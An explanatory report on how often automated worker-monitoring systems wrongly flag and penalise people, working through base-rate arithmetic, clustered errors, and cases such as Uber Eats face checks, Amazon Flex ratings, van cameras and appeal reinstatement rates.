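# Error tolerance for AI systems that monitor and penalise workers

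## Flags, penalties and the two ways a monitor can be wrong

A monitor here is any automated system that watches what people do and marks some of it as a suspected breach of the rules. Employers, gig-work platforms, examination boards and social networks use monitors to look for conduct such as slow work in a warehouse, fraud by a courier, cheating by an exam candidate or a forbidden image in a post. Some marks lead to lost pay or lost work, and some are mistakes. Whoever runs a monitor has to decide how many mistakes to tolerate, and somebody has to bear the burden of correcting them.

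The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Across the six countries, 14% of firms had software to penalise poor performance, while 23% had software to reward good performance. These figures include tools that automate only part of a manager's task, and not all of the tools use AI.

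### From observation to penalty

A monitor first observes something, such as a face, a delivery time or a photograph. If the observation looks suspicious, the monitor raises a flag, which is only a mark of suspicion. A person or an automatic rule then decides what to do about the flag. The decision may bring a penalty, meaning any loss that follows from the flag, from a warning to the end of the job. The worker may then contest the penalty through a button in an app, a complaint to an ombudsman or a lawsuit.

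Pa Edrissa Manjang became a courier for Uber Eats in the UK in November 2019. The app used face recognition to check couriers' identity, and Eastern Eye reported his complaint that it regularly asked him for new selfies although his appearance had not changed. According to Personnel Today, a failed check and the automated process that followed led to his removal from the platform in 2021. Uber Eats told him it had found "continued mismatches". He sued, with funding from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a drivers' union, and Uber Eats later reinstated him and settled out of court. In the BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the commission's chair complained that nobody had told Manjang his deactivation was under way or given him a clear route to challenge the technology. Uber still disputed the cause of his removal after the settlement. In The Independent's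 *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks*, a spokesperson said that the checks include "robust human review" and that automated verification was not the reason he lost access.

Exam proctoring, the remote supervision of candidates through their webcams, is a smaller case. The Ontario Ombudsman's *Please remain seated* (2022) describes a man who was locked out of a real-estate certificate programme after an online exam. The college accused him of leaving his seat, but he insisted that he had stayed put and that a glitch had marked him as an "imposter". The college acknowledged the error but did not clear him of cheating until the ombudsman took up the complaint.

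In content moderation, the person at risk is often not an employee. Instagram locked Gigi Coloma, a Miami realtor, out of her accounts in June 2025 on suspicion of child sexual exploitation. WLRN's *Username not found* (2025) reported that she traces about 80% of her income to social media. She guesses that the software misread a birthday picture of her and her niece with fangs and bat ears added by a filter, but Instagram's owner, Meta, never explained. Her appeal went unanswered for almost three months, and the account came back about a day after WLRN wrote to Meta. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that more than 500 people had contacted the BBC with complaints about bans.

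A flag does not always lead to a penalty. Reviewers of California's October 2020 online bar exam cut a list of 3,190 flagged candidates to 432, according to Bloomberg Law's *Calif. Bar Clears Thousands of Exam Takers Flagged for Cheating* (2020). The error rates of flags and penalties therefore need to be measured separately.

### Two errors and two rates

A monitor can flag someone who did nothing wrong, which is a false positive, or fail to flag someone who did, which is a miss. Penalising an innocent person is also a false positive, at a later stage. How often each error happens depends on the software and its threshold, the level of suspicion at which it raises a flag. The chance that a flag is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of monitored people or acts that actually break the rules.

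Suppose a delivery platform has 10,000 couriers, 1% of whom commit fraud in a given month. Its monitor flags 90% of the fraudsters and 2% of the honest couriers. Most buyers would think this monitor was fairly good.

| | Committed fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent couriers whom the monitor flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of real violations that it does not flag, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The wrongful share is the share of flags that fall on innocent couriers, here 198 out of 288, or 69%. The 2% and the 69% are based on the same 198 couriers, divided in the first case by all innocent couriers and in the second by all flags.

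In symbols, with *b* for the base rate, *f* for the false-positive rate and *m* for the miss rate:

wrongful share = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*)*b*]

The wrongful share in this formula depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of the couriers were fraudsters, the same monitor would flag 900 guilty and 180 honest people, and the wrongful share would fall to 17%. If only 0.1% were fraudsters, it would flag 9 guilty and about 200 honest people, and the share would rise to 96%. Half the flags would be wrong at a base rate of about 2.2%. A monitor that deters fraud therefore gets worse by this measure, because as fraudsters give up, honest people make up a larger share of those flagged, even if the software stays the same.

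People confuse the two rates because both seem to measure how often the monitor accuses an innocent person. An honest courier wants to know the chance that an innocent person is flagged, which is 2%, while a manager with a list of 288 flagged names wants to know the chance that a flagged person is innocent, which is 69%. A manager who hears "2% false positives" and concludes that each name is 98% likely to be guilty has used the first rate in place of the second. Statisticians call this mistake the confusion of the inverse, and in court it is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of what passengers will accept from automated screening, lists the difficulty of explaining "false positive" and "false negative" among the obstacles to measuring public opinion, and urges lawyers to understand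 base rates better.

Even specialists can misstate error rates. Meta publishes a figure it calls precision, the share of its removals that were correct, or 100% minus the wrongful share. Its explanatory page supposes a precision of 98% to 99%, then describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 removed items as "incorrectly identified as violating". By Meta's own formula, 100 to 200 would be mistakes.

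Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives real figures of both kinds. Meta mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, but about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. The first figure is close to a false-positive rate, since almost all posts are innocent, and the second is a wrongful share. A reader who saw only the first would think the system much more accurate than a reader who saw only the second.

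The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a more extreme version of the courier calculation. The council, which advises the US government on science, supposed a workforce of 10,000 with ten spies in it, and a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. At a threshold that caught eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also failed the test. At a threshold strict enough to fail only 39 loyal employees, eight spies got through. The strict threshold has a false-positive rate of 0.4%, yet 39 of the 41 people who fail are innocent. It also classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when nearly everyone is innocent. The courier monitor classifies 97.9% of couriers correctly, which is less than the 99% a monitor would achieve by never flagging anybody. The council advised any agency that screened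 with polygraphs to treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation, not as a basis for personnel action.

### Small chances, repeated

A false-positive rate means little without its unit. Suppose a platform checks every worker once a day, and each check wrongly flags 0.1% of honest workers. If the errors are independent, an honest worker has about a 78% chance (0.999^250) of getting through 250 working days without a flag, so about 22% of honest workers are wrongly flagged at least once in the year. Over a month of 21 working days, the same check wrongly flags about 2.1% of them at least once, which is close to the rate in the courier example. "0.1%" and "2%" can therefore describe the same monitor, and anyone comparing two products needs to know whether each vendor counts per check, per shift or per month.

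Tracking more signals, like monitoring for more days, raises the chance of a false flag. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, each with a 0.5% chance of an innocent match, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10 to the power of 35, effectively zero. But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, which raises the chance to about 0.02% per person, or about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. An investigator who concludes that 15 matches cannot be chance is using the first probability when the second applies.

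The 22% figure assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to recur for the same people, because whatever caused the first one (a face that the software reads badly, say, or a poor camera) is still there the next day. Manjang's repeated selfies fit that pattern. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) measured it in software that verifies people by their voices. Among 39 speakers, the quarter who were hardest to recognise accounted for 75% of the failures to recognise the right person. Speaker-recognition researchers call such a failure a miss, but for a worker whose login depends on the check it is a wrongful flag. The sample is small and the technology old. Doddington and colleagues also warned that some of the difference might come from the speakers' telephones rather than their voices, though a courier with a cheap phone could be wrongly flagged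 repeatedly for that reason too.

Far larger and more recent data, on hiring rather than punishment, point the same way. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) followed 3.4 million job applicants through the screening models of a single vendor, pymetrics. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The vendor kept each applicant's results on its test games and reused them for new applications for up to 330 days. The data cannot show whether those recommendations were mistaken, but they suggest that a worker misjudged by one platform's software could also be misjudged by another's if both platforms buy from the same supplier.

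Clustering changes who receives wrongful flags but not how many there are. The table keeps the average at 0.1% a day for 250 days and varies only the spread. Its middle row uses the proportions that Doddington and colleagues found.

| How the errors fall on honest workers | Flagged at least once in the year | Wrongful flags for each worker flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 22% | 1.1 |
| A quarter of workers attract three quarters of the errors | 19% | 1.3 |
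| A tenth of workers attract all the errors | 9% | 2.7 |

Whether a monitor's errors are independent from month to month matters a good deal for any rule that counts strikes. Suppose the courier platform penalises only people whom the monitor flags two months running, and the 100 fraudsters carry on as before. About 81 of them will be penalised. If errors are independent, only about 4 honest couriers will be penalised too (2% of 2% of 9,900), and the share of penalised couriers who are honest drops from 69% to 5%. If instead the monitor wrongly flags the same 198 honest couriers every month, all 198 are penalised and the share is 71%, so requiring a second flag does nothing to protect them. "Continued mismatches" may therefore mean only that the software keeps making the same mistake about the same person's face.

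Errors can also cluster in time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a steady rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. A quarterly average hides such a period, even though people lost posts during it.

### What a wrongful flag costs

How much an error matters depends on the penalty. The mildest is a query, such as a request for a new selfie or an explanation, which takes a few unpaid minutes. A warning doesn't immediately reduce pay but may count towards a harsher penalty later. Lost shifts reduce a worker's income, sometimes without any formal accusation to answer. Suspension stops the income temporarily, and dismissal ends it. On gig platforms, "deactivation" means temporarily or permanently removing a worker's access to the app. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues,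 2025) describes it as the algorithmic firing of independent contractors, who lack the legal protection against unfair dismissal that employees have.

Examiners also use graded measures. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, can withhold a result while it investigates, nullify the result, or permanently bar a candidate from sitting exams remotely. A panel of at least four people, two of them independent, decides how to handle irregular results. A candidate can appeal a nullified result on the ground that ACCA did not follow its procedures.

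A penalty can be more severe than its label suggests. Coloma's suspension was temporary, but she called those months "the worst summer of business", and she still does not know what she was supposed to have done. Severe penalties are not rare either. According to The Nation (2026), New York City's consumer and worker protection department found that Uber Eats had used automated rules to deactivate delivery workers over cancelled orders, even when the cancellations were not their fault. Uber agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 people who had lost access between December 2023 and September 2024. In *DCWP Commissioner Levine Delivers Remarks Announcing Settlements with Uber, Fantuan, and HungryPanda*, Levine (2026) said reactivation meant "Rent paid. Food on the table."

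If the platform in the courier example deactivated everyone it flagged, it would cut off 198 honest people in a month to stop 90 fraudsters. How many wrongful penalties are acceptable depends on the cost ratio, which is the harm of one wrongful penalty divided by the harm of one missed violation. An error tolerance suitable for queries will therefore be unsuitable for dismissals. There is also the question of who pays to undo wrongful penalties: the platform, the worker, or a third party such as the commission and the union that funded Manjang's case.

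A firm that does not pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models applicants who may try to cheat a selection rule. Deterrence in the model depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, so a firm can check half as often, punish twice as hard and deter cheats equally well. Checks cost the firm money. A fixed fraction of them wrongly flag honest applicants, but the firm pays nothing for that harm unless somebody makes it. The firm therefore checks as little as possible and sets the harshest penalty it can, an outcome known as the Becker corner after the economist Gary Becker. A planner who counts the harm to honest applicants, which in the model grows faster than the penalty, checks more and punishes less. The result assumes that a small chance of a harsh penalty deters people as well as a proportionally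 larger chance of a mild one, which may not be true of real workers. But managers do report unclear accountability for wrong decisions. In the OECD survey, 28% of those whose firms use software to manage workers did so, more than reported any other problem.

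## Defining the violation: evidence from delivery, ride-hailing and warehouses

Measuring a monitor's error rate requires first defining an error. The courier example assumed that each courier either had or had not committed fraud. Real monitors measure simpler things than misconduct, such as a late parcel, a short gap between two vehicles or an inactive scanner. A monitor can record such an event correctly and still cause the wrong person to be penalised.

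In a sensing error, the system records an event that did not happen, as when a camera detects a stop sign on a road that has none. In an attribution error, the event happened but was outside the worker's control, as when a locked gate makes a parcel late. In a rule error, the worker caused the event, but the event is poor evidence of misconduct. For example, an employee whose output drops after an exceptionally good week may have returned to their normal level.

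A vendor's accuracy figure may cover only sensing errors. Suppose a van camera raises 100 flags for driving too close to the vehicle in front. In 5 cases the gap was long enough, and in another 40 a car had just cut in. The vendor checks only whether the camera measured the gap correctly, so it reports that 95% of the flags are right. The drivers say that 45% are wrong, because they don't count it as a violation when another car cuts in. A better camera could remove only 5 of the 45 flags they dispute.

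### Late parcels and locked gates

Amazon's Flex service, started in 2015, uses self-employed drivers to deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars. Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) reported that software recorded whether drivers reached the delivery station when they had said they would, finished the route within the set time and followed customers' requests, such as hiding a parcel behind a planter. About 95% of parcels arrived on time and without problems, and the software searched the other 5% for patterns. It rated each driver Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk, mostly on punctuality, and decided who got more routes and who lost access. Tiran Bajgiran, a Harvard law student writing on the labour-law blog OnLabor, says Amazon also tracked seat-belt use, braking, cornering and touches on the phone screen. Drivers did not know how Amazon calculated the rating.

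Stephen Normandin had driven for Amazon Flex in Phoenix for almost four years, with high ratings. From August 2020 Amazon gave him some deliveries to apartment complexes before dawn, when the gates were still locked. The app's instructions for that situation were to leave parcels at the main office, but the office was closed too. He phoned the customer and then driver support, who could not reach the customer either. Around the same time he could not open a parcel locker, and after 30 minutes on the phone, support told him to take the parcels back. His rating fell sharply and took six weeks to recover. On 2 October Amazon emailed him to say that his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level" and that it was terminating him.

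If his account is right, these were attribution errors. The deliveries did fail, so a more accurate clock or GPS signal would not have helped him. Amazon had evidence in his favour, because its support staff had taken his calls about the gate and the locker.

Neddra Lira, an Amazon Flex driver in Texas, sometimes queued for up to an hour at the station, which put her behind schedule before she set off. When she found a nail in her tyre, Amazon asked her to bring the parcels back, then lowered her rating from Great to At Risk for abandoning the route. Her rating recovered, and on 1 October 2020 Amazon emailed her that her standing was "great". The next day it emailed again to end her access for an unspecified violation of the terms of service. She asked what she had done but never found out. Because Amazon didn't name the violation, nobody outside the company can tell whether this was an error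 or, if so, what kind.

Bad luck can look like a bad habit in such data. Lira estimates that she delivered about 8,000 parcels. At the average rate of 5%, about 400 would have been late or gone wrong in some other way. A driver who is often given early routes to gated complexes will often find the gates locked, and software that searches for patterns will detect this one. A customer waiting at home knows only that the parcel is late. Bloomberg contrasts this with ride-hailing, where the passenger sits in the same traffic jam as the driver and is less likely to blame the driver for it.

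Flex also had a rule error. According to a person familiar with the programme, its designers at first allowed drivers too little time to reach the station. Drivers eager for work accepted slots when they were too far away to arrive in time, and Amazon corrected the rule only after many drivers' ratings had plunged. A sudden fall in the ratings of many previously good drivers suggests a bad rule, since they are unlikely all to have become careless at once.

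Bloomberg interviewed 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly terminated them. Amazon called the claims of unfair termination anecdotal and said they did not reflect the experience of the vast majority of drivers. The interviews are enough to show how such errors happen but not how often, and Amazon's published reply did not include an error rate. Amazon also said it investigates all driver appeals, but this does not mean that a person checks every flag before a driver loses work. Drivers had ten days to appeal, were not paid while they waited, and could then pay $200 to go to arbitration.

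Former managers told Bloomberg that Amazon had expected the software to make mistakes, but had decided that trusting it was cheaper than paying people to investigate wrongful firings, as long as drivers were easy to replace. A former engineer said executives knew that the system would go badly wrong for some drivers and debated only how much of that to accept. Amazon was in effect setting an error tolerance, and by the managers' account it based that tolerance on its own costs rather than the drivers'.

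Amazon's deactivation policy, which took effect on 1 January 2025, lists 19 duties, and Amazon may deactivate a driver for any material violation (Amazon, 2025). The policy does not state how many late deliveries are too many, how Amazon calculates a driver's standing or how a driver can appeal.

Some of the duties allow for innocent causes. Drivers need not follow unreasonable customer instructions, and the ban on causing economic harm covers only intentional harm. The duty to deliver on time has no such exception. Drivers must also stay at the station until they receive their parcels, so a driver stuck in a queue like Lira's may have to break one rule to obey another. The policy requires drivers to tell Amazon immediately about anything that impairs delivery. These reports could provide evidence to excuse a late parcel, if Amazon uses them when it calculates standings.

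### Faces that do not match

Since 2019 Amazon has also required Flex drivers to upload selfies regularly, to stop several people sharing one account. Bajgiran quotes a driver whom Amazon terminated because "the images you provided did not meet the requirements", and who could only guess that this meant the selfies. Drivers on internet forums blamed facial-recognition failures on a haircut, a shaved beard, weight loss or poor lighting. Nobody has verified these stories, but they are plausible, because all of these things change the image the software compares. The violation is someone else using the account, so if the software rejects a selfie of the right person, it has made a sensing error.

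Manjang's lawsuit against Uber Eats alleged an error of this kind. Uber introduced its identity check partly to satisfy UK licensing requirements, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*, and couriers must pass it before they can work. A courier whom the software wrongly rejects therefore starts losing income before anyone has judged whether he did anything wrong.

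Eastern Eye's *Uber Eats driver gets payout over racially-biased face scans* reported that the software came from Microsoft. According to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Uber Eats compensates driver after its AI facial recognition tool discriminated*, Microsoft had previously admitted that its face recognition works less well for people from ethnic minorities. Because Manjang is of African descent, the software is more likely to have misread his face than an average error rate for all couriers would suggest, though this does not prove that it did.

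According to *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024), Manjang filed his claim in October 2021 and Uber tried to have it struck out. A judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that ruling in September 2023. The case was still at a preliminary stage when the two sides settled in March 2024, almost two and a half years after he filed. According to Biometric Update, Manjang had applied three times to amend his claims as Uber revealed more about its checks, and he disputed that any human had taken part in his. The settlement did not decide whether the software had failed to recognise him or whether a person had looked at the photographs.

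Such errors tend to recur for the same person, so asking for more selfies is a weak way to settle the dispute. A video call or an identity document that a person inspects would give evidence that does not depend on the software.

### Cameras in delivery vans

Amazon's van cameras have drawn complaints of all three kinds. Amazon announced in February 2021 that it would put Netradyne cameras in its branded delivery vans. By that September more than half of its US fleet had them, according to Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021). The drivers work for about 2,000 small delivery companies under contract to Amazon. Managers receive clips rather than a live stream. As Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union explains, the device itself determines when to send them a clip and when to speak a warning to the driver.

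Netradyne calls a flag an "event". Amazon combined the events with other measures into a weekly score for each delivery company. Vice obtained internal documents that set out the definitions and the rates for a top score of "fantastic".

| Event | Definition | Rate for a "fantastic" score |
|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle in front | Typically 5 or fewer per 100 trips |
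| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone or talking on one | Fewer than 5 per 100 routes |
| Sign and signal violations | Passing a stop sign without a full stop, making an illegal U-turn or running a red light (which counts as 10 events) | 50 or fewer per 100 trips |

These definitions are much more exact than "on time" or "acceptable standing". Even so, a driver in Oklahoma said the camera mistook yield signs for stop signs and reported stop signs on dirt roads that had none. A former driver in Alabama said it flagged him for distraction when he checked his mirrors. Amazon's definition of distraction does not include checking mirrors, so this was also a sensing error.

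Derek, a driver in Los Angeles, complained of an attribution error. When other cars cut in front of him, the camera told him to keep a safe distance. The definition of the violation covers any gap of 0.6 seconds or less, whichever driver created it. Amazon could have excluded the first few seconds after another vehicle enters the lane. Footage from just before the event would show whether a vehicle had done so.

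The stop-sign rule was a poor measure of careful driving. Where a bush or tree blocked the view, drivers stopped beyond the sign to see the crossing, and the camera recorded a violation. Several drivers told Vice that they had begun to stop twice, once before the sign for the camera and again where they could see.

This complicates Amazon's evidence that the cameras work. The company said that sign and signal violations had fallen by 77% since it installed them. A commentary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harm reports, notes that part of the fall may reflect drivers learning to avoid false flags, perhaps by driving less safely. The 77% figure relies on the same definitions that drivers were trying to satisfy. Amazon also said that accidents had fallen by 48%, which is better evidence because accidents do not depend on the camera's definitions. But Vice reported no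 comparison with similar vans without cameras, so it is unclear how much of that fall the cameras caused.

Companies can also fail to pass a tolerance on to their workers. Amazon allowed companies a certain number of events, but one company's owner told drivers that a single event would lose them their bonus. Suppose the camera wrongly records an event on 2% of trips and a driver makes five trips a week. The company would have 2 false events per 100 trips, well below the 5 that Amazon tolerates for following distance. Yet if the errors are independent, a faultless driver would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of losing the bonus each week.

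Amazon told Vice that its employees review every appealed event. The owner of a delivery company in Washington state replied that appeals weren't worthwhile because there were too many events to review and too little chance of success.

### Inactive scanners

Amazon's French warehouses used handheld scanners to track goods and monitor the people handling them. Three of the resulting measures led to a dispute with CNIL, the French data-protection regulator. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), "idle time" marked any period of ten minutes or more in which a scanner was inactive, and "latency under ten minutes" marked interruptions of between one and ten minutes. The "Stow Machine Gun" marked an error when an employee scanned an item for storage less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon reasoned that working this fast would probably cause a stock error or a safety risk.

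Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a close reading of the regulator's decision, reports that Amazon said idle time was usually caused by a technical problem, an employee who had not mastered the task and needed help, or excessive unauthorised breaks. Only the last is misconduct, but all three appeared on a supervisor's dashboard as the same blue bar. Too much idle time could lead to an "awareness letter" to discuss retraining, and disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed. In Britain, HRreview's *Amazon fined millions for ‘excessive’ worker surveillance* mentions a similar system in which three productivity flags could lead to dismissal. A worker at an unreliable workstation could receive three flags without taking any unauthorised breaks.

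Employees could also get an awareness letter if their weekly performance fell by more than 10% from the week before. Someone who normally handles 1,000 items a week, handles 1,120 in one good week and then returns to 1,000 would get a letter for the 10.7% fall, while a colleague who handles 900 every week would get none under this rule. Comparing each worker's performance with their own average over several weeks would make this rule error less likely.

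CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. It objected that the company was measuring interruptions so precisely that employees might have to justify every one. Amazon called the findings "factually incorrect", according to CPO Magazine, but said it would drop the 1.25-second measure and raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes. It also appealed.

On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut Amazon's fine to €15 million, as ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) records. The court held that the measures were lawful, but that Amazon had no good reason to keep all of them for 31 days. According to PPC Land, the court found that the 1.25-second measure helped Amazon find and correct storage errors and did not impose a working speed. Idle time counted only after ten consecutive minutes on certain tasks,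 and latency only just before and after scheduled breaks. The reduced fine is much smaller than the nearly €825 million fine on Uber over automated decisions that CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* announced.

The ruling concerned privacy, so it does not establish that an idle scanner is good evidence of misconduct. Ten inactive minutes may justify sending a supervisor to see what is wrong without justifying a disciplinary letter. A longer threshold would produce fewer flags, but not necessarily more accurate ones. If equipment faults tend to last longer than unauthorised breaks, a larger share of flags would be wrongful with a 30-minute threshold than with a ten-minute one.

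Privacy and accuracy also conflict here. CNIL argued that weekly statistics for each employee were enough to assess performance. Weekly totals are less intrusive, but they cannot show whether 40 idle minutes came from a broken scanner or long breaks. One compromise is to record the cause when the interruption happens, then delete the second-by-second data.

### Writing the violation down

Whoever sets the rule should first define the violation as a statement that evidence could disprove. "The driver had the parcel and access to the address in time, but delivered it after the window closed" meets this standard because someone with the right records could check each part of it, whereas "The driver is unreliable" is too vague to check. One way to test a definition is to give two people the same records and see whether they reach the same answer.

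The next step is to list the innocent causes that would produce the same signal. Workers should help with this, since they already know about the locked gates and the queue at the station. For each cause, the list should name the data that would reveal it and who holds them. Applied to the cases above, the result might look like this:

| Signal | Violation to be shown | Innocent causes | Data that would tell them apart |
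|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | The driver had the parcel and access in time but delivered late | Station queue, locked gate, snow | Handover time, support calls, a photograph of the gate, other drivers' times on the same road |
| Gap of 0.6 seconds or less | The driver closed the gap, or left it that short after another car cut in | A car that cut in moments before | Footage from before and after the flag |
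| Scanner inactive for ten minutes | The worker stopped outside a permitted break, with work to do and working equipment | Equipment fault, no items to process, need for help | Fault logs, the queue of items, activity at neighbouring stations, training records |
| Selfie does not match | Somebody else was using the account | Haircut, poor light, software that reads some faces badly | A video call or an identity document checked by a person |

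Some of these data will not exist. The employer can start collecting them, though this may mean watching workers more closely, or it can narrow the definition of the violation to what its existing records can prove. If it does neither, it should do nothing harsher in response to the signal than ask the worker about it. The employer should also be responsible for finding relevant records that it already holds, because the worker may not be able to get them. Normandin, for example, had no access to the support logs that Amazon held.

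Checking individual flags will not expose a rule error, because a reviewer who applies the stop-sign definition correctly will confirm that the driver passed the sign without stopping, however safe the manoeuvre was. To test the rule, the employer needs to compare flags with the harm they are supposed to predict, for example by checking whether drivers with more stop-sign events also have more accidents, after adjusting for mileage and route type. The employer can also run a proposed rule on past records before attaching any penalty to it. If the rule would have penalised many workers whose good conduct nobody disputes, the employer should rewrite it before paying for a more accurate monitor.

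## Measuring how often the monitor is wrong

An employer can count how often its monitor is wrong once it has defined a violation in terms that evidence can disprove. Many people instead quote the overturn rate, the share of contested penalties later reversed, which is easy to obtain because platforms and unions already count appeals. But this rate depends on who contests and how well reviewers judge, as well as on the monitor's mistakes.

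### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Suppose the courier platform deactivates all 288 people its monitor flagged, of whom 198 are honest and 90 committed fraud. Half of the honest couriers contest the decision, but only a tenth of the fraudsters do. Among those who contest, reviewers reinstate 80% of the honest couriers and, by mistake, 20% of the fraudsters.

| | Honest | Committed fraud | Total |
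|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated | 198 | 90 | 288 |
| Contested | 99 | 9 | 108 |
| Reinstated | 79 | 2 | 81 |

The overturn rate is 81 out of 108, or 75%, which is close to the wrongful share of deactivations (69%) only by coincidence. The overturn rate can change even when the monitor makes the same 198 mistakes. If the appeal form is so discouraging that only a tenth of the honest couriers use it, the rate drops to about 62%, and only 6% of all deactivated couriers get their work back. If half of the honest couriers appeal but reviewers reinstate only 10% of those who do, and no fraudsters, the rate is 9%.

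In symbols, let *w* be the wrongful share of penalties. Let *c*₁ and *c*₀ be the shares of innocent and guilty people who contest, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ the shares of those contests that succeed. Then:

overturn rate = [*w* *c*₁ *r*₁ + (1 − *w*) *c*₀ *r*₀] / [*w* *c*₁ + (1 − *w*) *c*₀]

Someone who knows only the overturn rate has one equation with five unknowns, so almost any wrongful share is compatible with it.

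Reviewers sometimes uphold wrongful penalties. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) describes how Uber rejected the temporary licence of Aiesha Knowles, a driver in the Chicago area, as fake. She appealed and lost. Days after a television station asked about her case, Uber reactivated her account, apologised and paid her an estimate of what she could have earned in the three months she was locked out. Uber said that a human reviewer, not AI, had misjudged the document. Until the station called, any count of appeals would have classed her removal as correct.

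A reinstatement does not prove that the penalty was wrong, either. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) describes Joe Covington, who had been trying to get back on Uber since 2022. Uber still maintained that his vehicle inspection document contained altered dates, which he denies, but it let him return because it had "banned [him] under previous policies". Settlements also make wrongful penalties harder to count, because a company may settle to avoid a more expensive hearing, whether or not the driver broke a rule. The drivers' union in Washington State told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that a case can end in reactivation, a payment or both, and that most cases settle before the final stage.

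### Three reinstatement rates

Reinstatement figures for ride-hailing drivers in the United States differ too widely to be read as error rates. In Washington State, platforms reportedly reversed 80% of contested deactivations. A New York drivers' group reports reinstatement in 90% of the cases it opened. In Chicago, fewer than 4% of more than 30,000 removed drivers returned. If these were error rates, the same companies would have been wrong about nearly every driver they removed in New York and very few in Chicago.

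The Washington figure comes from a resolution centre that Seattle set up for drivers and the Drivers Union ran. Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023), in *Deactivation with and without Representation*, studied the centre by analysing about 1,400 cases from July 2021 to January 2023, surveying 134 drivers and holding focus groups with 16. According to Yoon-Hendricks (2023), in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*, about 80% of the drivers whom the union assisted through the centre got their accounts back. That figure excludes drivers who gave up or used only the companies' own channels. Lyft objected that the study ignored those channels, which is a good reason not to apply the 80% to all appeals.

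Some of these limits have been left out when the figure is repeated. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues describe it in one place as the share of decisions that platforms overturn "upon appeal" and in another, more precisely, as the share overturned when drivers "qualified for representation".

Even among the assisted drivers, the 80% reactivation rate does not measure how many were wrongly deactivated. Over half of the centre's cases concerned minor issues, such as an expired licence, a scanned document in place of an original, or a false finding in a background check. A driver who was correctly flagged for an expired licence and then renewed it counts as reactivated, as does a driver who was cleared of a false finding. About 44% of the deactivations concerned safety, and some of those drivers were not at fault, for example because a drunk driver had hit them.

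Later figures from Washington will have yet another denominator. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* explains that drivers can appeal through the statewide centre if they lose access for three days or more, but not if they lost it for assault, harassment, discrimination, fraud or driving under the influence. A driver wrongly accused of fraud would therefore not appear in the overturn rate.

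New York's 90% comes from the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' organisation partly funded by Uber. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* quotes the guild's president as saying that more than 4,000 drivers won reinstatement in 2024, or "90% of all cases opened". The rate is therefore out of about 4,400 cases that the guild took on. Uber could not confirm the number and said that the guild submits cases for drivers deactivated more than a year ago, so the total might include older deactivations.

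Old cases are still real reinstatements, but because of them, nobody can calculate a rate by dividing the 4,000 by the number of drivers deactivated in 2024. Other figures suggest that Uber has a point. Uber told Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, that fewer than 2% of its New York drivers had a permanent deactivation in the first half of 2025. Wishnia puts that at about 1,500 people, which would be about 3,000 in a full year. Unless Uber deactivated many more drivers in 2024, the guild's 4,000 must include old cases, drivers removed by Lyft or deactivations that were never permanent.

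The guild's explanation supports the last of these. Its spokesperson told Wishnia that companies often "permanently" deactivate drivers over late vehicle inspections or missing licensing paperwork, then reactivate them once they have fixed the problem. These drivers really were late with the inspection or missing the paperwork. The spokesperson said false accusations by riders are harder to reverse, though evidence such as dash-cam footage can disprove them. The review panel that Uber set up with the guild also excluded some of the most serious cases, including appeals over criminal activity, such as theft or reckless driving, and over physical or sexual altercations (Uber, 2020).

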